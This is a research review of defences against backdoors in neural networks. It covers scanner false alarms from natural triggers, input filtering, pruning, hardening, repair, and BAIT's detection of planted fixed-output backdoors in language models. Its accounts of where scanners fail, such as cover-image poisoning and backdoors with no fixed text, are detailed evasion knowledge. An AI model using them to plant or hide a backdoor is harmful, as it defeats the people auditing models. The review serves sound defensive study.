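A scanner that finds a small trigger in a clean model will report a backdoor that nobody planted. In an example from *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a patch of 25 by 25 pixels made an ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of small bird. The patch contained shapes like a junco's eyes and beak, so the scanner had found part of what distinguishes the two birds.

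Similar classes make this more likely. In one TrojAI model, two classes of artificial road sign were both blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle. The scanner found a trigger resembling the second sign's symbol. Changing the symbol turns one sign into the other, so the model's change of label was correct.

The scanner's limit on trigger size matters too. In the second TrojAI round, planted patches covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner had to allow large triggers to catch them all. But with a limit of 3,200 pixels, a scanner called ABS could raise false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

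Reese and colleagues counted the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and 1% to 3% in the other three. Over all 12 rounds, they made up 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7.3%. The share in the second round was 3%, whereas Liu and colleagues write that up to 40% of that round's clean models had natural backdoors. The two figures measure different things, since the 3% comes from a separate test set and leaves out any model that most teams judged correctly.

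Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when planted backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 in a repository has a planted backdoor, and a scanner catches every one but also flags 4% of clean models. The scanner will flag about 40 clean models for every backdoored one.

### Separating planted triggers from inherent ones

EX-RAY tries to remove false alarms by checking whether a trigger uses the ordinary differences between two classes. Reese and colleagues explain the idea with two people who differ only in their noses, so swapping the noses swaps their identities. EX-RAY looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values can be swapped between the two classes to make the model give each class the other's label. It then does the same for images with and without the trigger. If the two sets overlap a lot, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural.

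In tests on models from TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, this removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms but also increased missed backdoors by 0% to 30%. Liu and colleagues call this increase small, but 30% is not small for someone who scans a model because they fear a planted backdoor.

They discard natural triggers because they consider them inevitable and think a model's creator shouldn't be blamed for them. They suggest publishing information about similar classes with each model to warn users. All six, including Tao, later contributed to the 2024 study that calls inherent backdoors equally dangerous. The same trigger is therefore a false alarm for a defender worried about tampering, but a real finding for one worried about someone searching the clean model for triggers.

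Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, reduce the influence of ordinary features during the scan itself. They explain their method with a simple model that scores class $k$ by multiplying an input's features $y$ by a list of weights $w_k$. A scanner can look for the highest possible score,

$$l_k = \max_{\|y\|=1} w_k^{\top}y,$$

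and flag a class whose score is unusually high. But a clean class with very distinctive features can also score highly. Yang and colleagues therefore only allow values of $y$ that are orthogonal (at right angles) to the features of clean examples from class $k$. In this simple model, training builds the weights of a clean class entirely from its own examples, so its score falls to zero. The target class keeps the part of its score that comes from the trigger.

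For example, suppose a clean class has weights $(5, 0, 0)$ and the target class has $(0, 3, 2)$, where the 2 comes from a planted trigger. Their highest scores are 5 and about 3.6, so the clean class looks more suspicious. Removing each class's ordinary features leaves scores of 0 and 2, so the target class now looks more suspicious.

Features in a real network do not separate this neatly, so the method penalises overlap with ordinary features instead of forbidding it. It needs about ten clean images per class. Yang and colleagues added it to several existing scanners and tested them on ten clean models per dataset, scanning each model five times. The table gives the share of scans that raised a false alarm, with and without the method.

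| Scanner | CIFAR-10 | German road signs | 40 classes of Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBD | 14%, then 4% | 24%, then 14% | 22%, then 12% |
| PT-RED | 38%, then 28% | 58%, then 34% | 0%, then 0% |
| Neural Cleanse | 28%, then 30% | 38%, then 26% | 90%, then 72% |

A difference of two percentage points amounts to one scan, so Neural Cleanse was not meaningfully worse on CIFAR-10. But its false alarms on Tiny-ImageNet make it almost useless there, with or without the change.

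The change also helped MMBD find planted backdoors. Its detection rate rose from 66% to 96% for a label-specific BadNets attack that poisoned 0.1% of CIFAR-10. The rate was only 70% when the poisoner also put the trigger on correctly labelled images of other classes. Yang and colleagues present this variant as a new attack, though it closely resembles Tang and colleagues' use of cover images in 2019. Backdoors that warp the image were even harder to detect, and the improved MMBD found only 20% of the label-specific ones.

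Neither EX-RAY nor this method is suitable for finding inherent triggers, because both were designed to ignore triggers made of a class's ordinary features, and many inherent triggers are probably of this kind.

### Checking inputs while the model is in use

A defender can also check each input without changing the model. STRIP blends the input with many clean images and measures how much the model's answers vary. The answers vary a lot for an ordinary photograph, but a planted sticker tends to force the same answer every time. STRIP therefore rejects inputs whose answers vary too little.

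Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on inherent triggers in 20 ImageNet models, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images and a threshold that rejects 1% of clean images. They counted a model as protected if fewer than 20% of the triggered images got through. STRIP protected four of the 20 models against universal patch triggers and one against label-specific ones. It protected none against triggers that change abstract features such as colour and texture. Even on a protected model, an attacker who can keep submitting images may get one through after a few attempts.

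Tao and colleagues explain that inherent triggers use features the model learned normally, and blending mixes these with the features of the clean images. They say Activation Clustering, which looks for a separate group of triggered inputs in the network's last hidden layer, fails for the same reason. It rated many sets of purely clean images as more suspicious than sets that included triggered ones.

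Certified defences aim to guarantee the correct answer for any trigger within certain limits. PatchCleanser masks different parts of the image and checks whether the model's answer changes. If a mask hides the whole trigger and the rest of the image is still recognisable, the model can answer correctly. In Tao and colleagues' tests, PatchCleanser certified 0.20% of images with inherent patches and no images with the three other kinds of trigger they tried.

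Their explanation is that PatchCleanser is not meant for large or spread-out triggers, because a mask big enough to hide the trigger also hides what is in the picture. This doesn't clearly account for the result on patches, since the inherent VGG16 patch covered only 0.9% of the image. One possible reason is that a "patch" could be too scattered for a small mask to cover, because their search limits how many pixels change but doesn't require them to be adjacent.

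A second certified method, designed for faint patterns, certified 66% of images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 41% on CIFAR-10. It certified none when inherent patches were added, as expected, because its guarantee covers only small changes to each pixel.

### Pruning, adversarial training and hardening

Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs, which makes sense against planted triggers because the backdoored BadNets network had neurons that responded only to the trigger sticker. But inherent triggers use neurons that the model needs to process clean inputs. When Tao and colleagues pruned clean CIFAR-10 models and searched for triggers again, pixel triggers worked as well as before, and feature triggers only slightly less well. They report similar results for two other repair methods.

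Adversarial training teaches a model to give the correct answer on images altered to fool it. Tao and colleagues tested five ImageNet models trained this way, with different limits on the size of the alterations. Patch triggers still worked more than 70% of the time on the models with lower limits. On the model with the highest limit, their search found no patch small enough to count, but the model's accuracy on unaltered images was only 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for an ordinary model.

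The results for feature triggers were less regular. Their success rate was 20% on a model trained against fairly small alterations, which had 70.43% clean accuracy, but 60% on a model trained against larger ones. Stronger adversarial training therefore doesn't always protect better against inherent triggers, although such round percentages may come from a small number of images.

Adversarial training may also make scanning harder. The clean models that at least half of the TrojAI teams misjudged tended to have had more of it than other clean models, but Reese and colleagues did not see this in every round and did not establish whether the training caused the mistakes.

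Model hardening is more promising because the defender searches for triggers while retraining the model and teaches it to give the correct answer when they are present. Tao and colleagues hardened one CIFAR-10 model with patches and, separately, with feature triggers.

| | Original model | Hardened with patches | Hardened with feature triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
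| Patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Dynamic | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Input-aware | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Composite | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0.00% |
| Sunrise tint | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

Apart from the first row, the figures are attack success rates. Hardening with patches also helped against the two types of trigger whose pattern varies with the input, but helped much less against the tint. A defender therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of trigger to harden against. Tao and colleagues do not report a model hardened with both kinds, so it is unknown how much accuracy this would lose.

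Neither version had any effect on composite triggers, but it is doubtful whether those count as backdoors. Patches still succeeded 27% of the time, which is more worrying, particularly if the attacker can try several pictures.

### Repairing a model with a planted backdoor

Repair works better on injected backdoors than on natural ones, as Liu and colleagues report. Poisoning teaches the model something abnormal, which a defender can try to undo. In one TrojAI project on text models, a team retrained the models using triggers its scanner had reconstructed, which cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

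Reese and colleagues nevertheless conclude that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem. The methods in their programme reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that a repaired model was clean.

Published results probably make repair look easier than it is. Abad and colleagues write in the introduction to their 2025 review that over 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in the conclusion that 73% were tested only on those two. Either way, a typical test uses small images and few classes. Only 58% of the papers consider an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it, and about 5% report how long the defence takes to run.

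In experiments, a repair method called NAD, which retrains the model with the help of a clean one, was among the best on MNIST and CIFAR-100 but badly damaged accuracy on ImageNet. Several defences also harmed models that had not been poisoned. On clean CIFAR-100 models, average accuracy ranged from 82.4% down to 3.6%, depending on the defence. Repairing a model as a precaution may therefore do more harm than good.

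### Large language models

Reese and colleagues conclude in their executive summary that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because the number of possible inputs is huge and new triggers are subtle. Yet in their programme's 2024 language-model round, two teams had perfect scores.

One of those teams used BAIT, which searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model write a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT tries possible first words and checks whether the model gives unusually high probability to the words that follow. Its average score was 0.98 across 125 models, about half of them backdoored.

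The good results and the bleak conclusion are compatible because the contest's backdoors made the model write a fixed text of 5 to 20 words. A backdoor that makes a model answer any harmful request has no fixed text for BAIT to find. For the same reason, BAIT would probably miss an inherent trigger that changes the model's general behaviour. Its success shows that defenders can find one kind of planted backdoor without guessing the trigger, but many other kinds remain.

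### Triggers that still work after a repair

Many repairs aim to stop one known trigger from working. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) report that other triggers can still succeed on most images after a repair has reduced the planted trigger's success rate to roughly chance. They argue that poisoning creates a weakness in the model that many patterns can exploit, so a defence has to remove the weakness as well as the known trigger.

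These other triggers are computed separately for each image, so they lack the uniformity that distinguishes a backdoor from a set of adversarial examples. The researchers tested clean models only with the original planted trigger, and took its failure as confirmation that those models had no inherent backdoor. But they did not run the same search on the clean models. If it also succeeded there, the repaired models might be no more vulnerable than clean ones.

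Abad and colleagues (2026) also conclude that detection should be easier than people thought, because a defender only has to find some pattern that activates the backdoor, not the original trigger. But if clean models respond to similar patterns, finding one is weak evidence of a backdoor, and the defender again faces false alarms.

The finding blurs the distinction between injected and inherent backdoors. A trigger that still works in a repaired model may come from the poisoning or may have existed without it, and a defender who has only the model can't easily tell which. The distinction still matters for deciding whether to stop trusting a supplier, or whether going back to the original weights would help. It matters much less for deciding whether the repaired model is safe to use. For that, the defender has to search for new triggers, as they would with a clean model, because retesting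 the old one is not enough.

### Defences for each kind of access

The table lists the main defences against each kind of attacker. In every case, the defender can also filter inputs while the model is in use.

| Attacker's access | Defences that address it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting inputs only | Limiting and monitoring queries | Cerreta and Costa estimate that limits would make a search much slower, but did not test them |
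| Reading a clean model and holding a few inputs | Model hardening; adversarial training | Hardening cut patch success from 95% to 27% on one model but did not affect composite triggers; adversarial training cost a lot of accuracy (Tao and colleagues) |
| Contributing training data | Data filtering; training methods that resist poison; scanning and repair afterwards | Only one defence worked well on ImageNet, and it ruined accuracy on CIFAR-100 (the 2025 review by Abad and colleagues) |
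| Controlling the training procedure | Training in-house; scanning the delivered model | Scanners did well in most contest rounds, but complete removal is unsolved (Reese and colleagues), and some planted backdoors are provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions |
| Altering and redistributing weights | Comparing the file with the original; scanning | A comparison exposes any change, provided that the attacker hasn't also replaced the published fingerprint |
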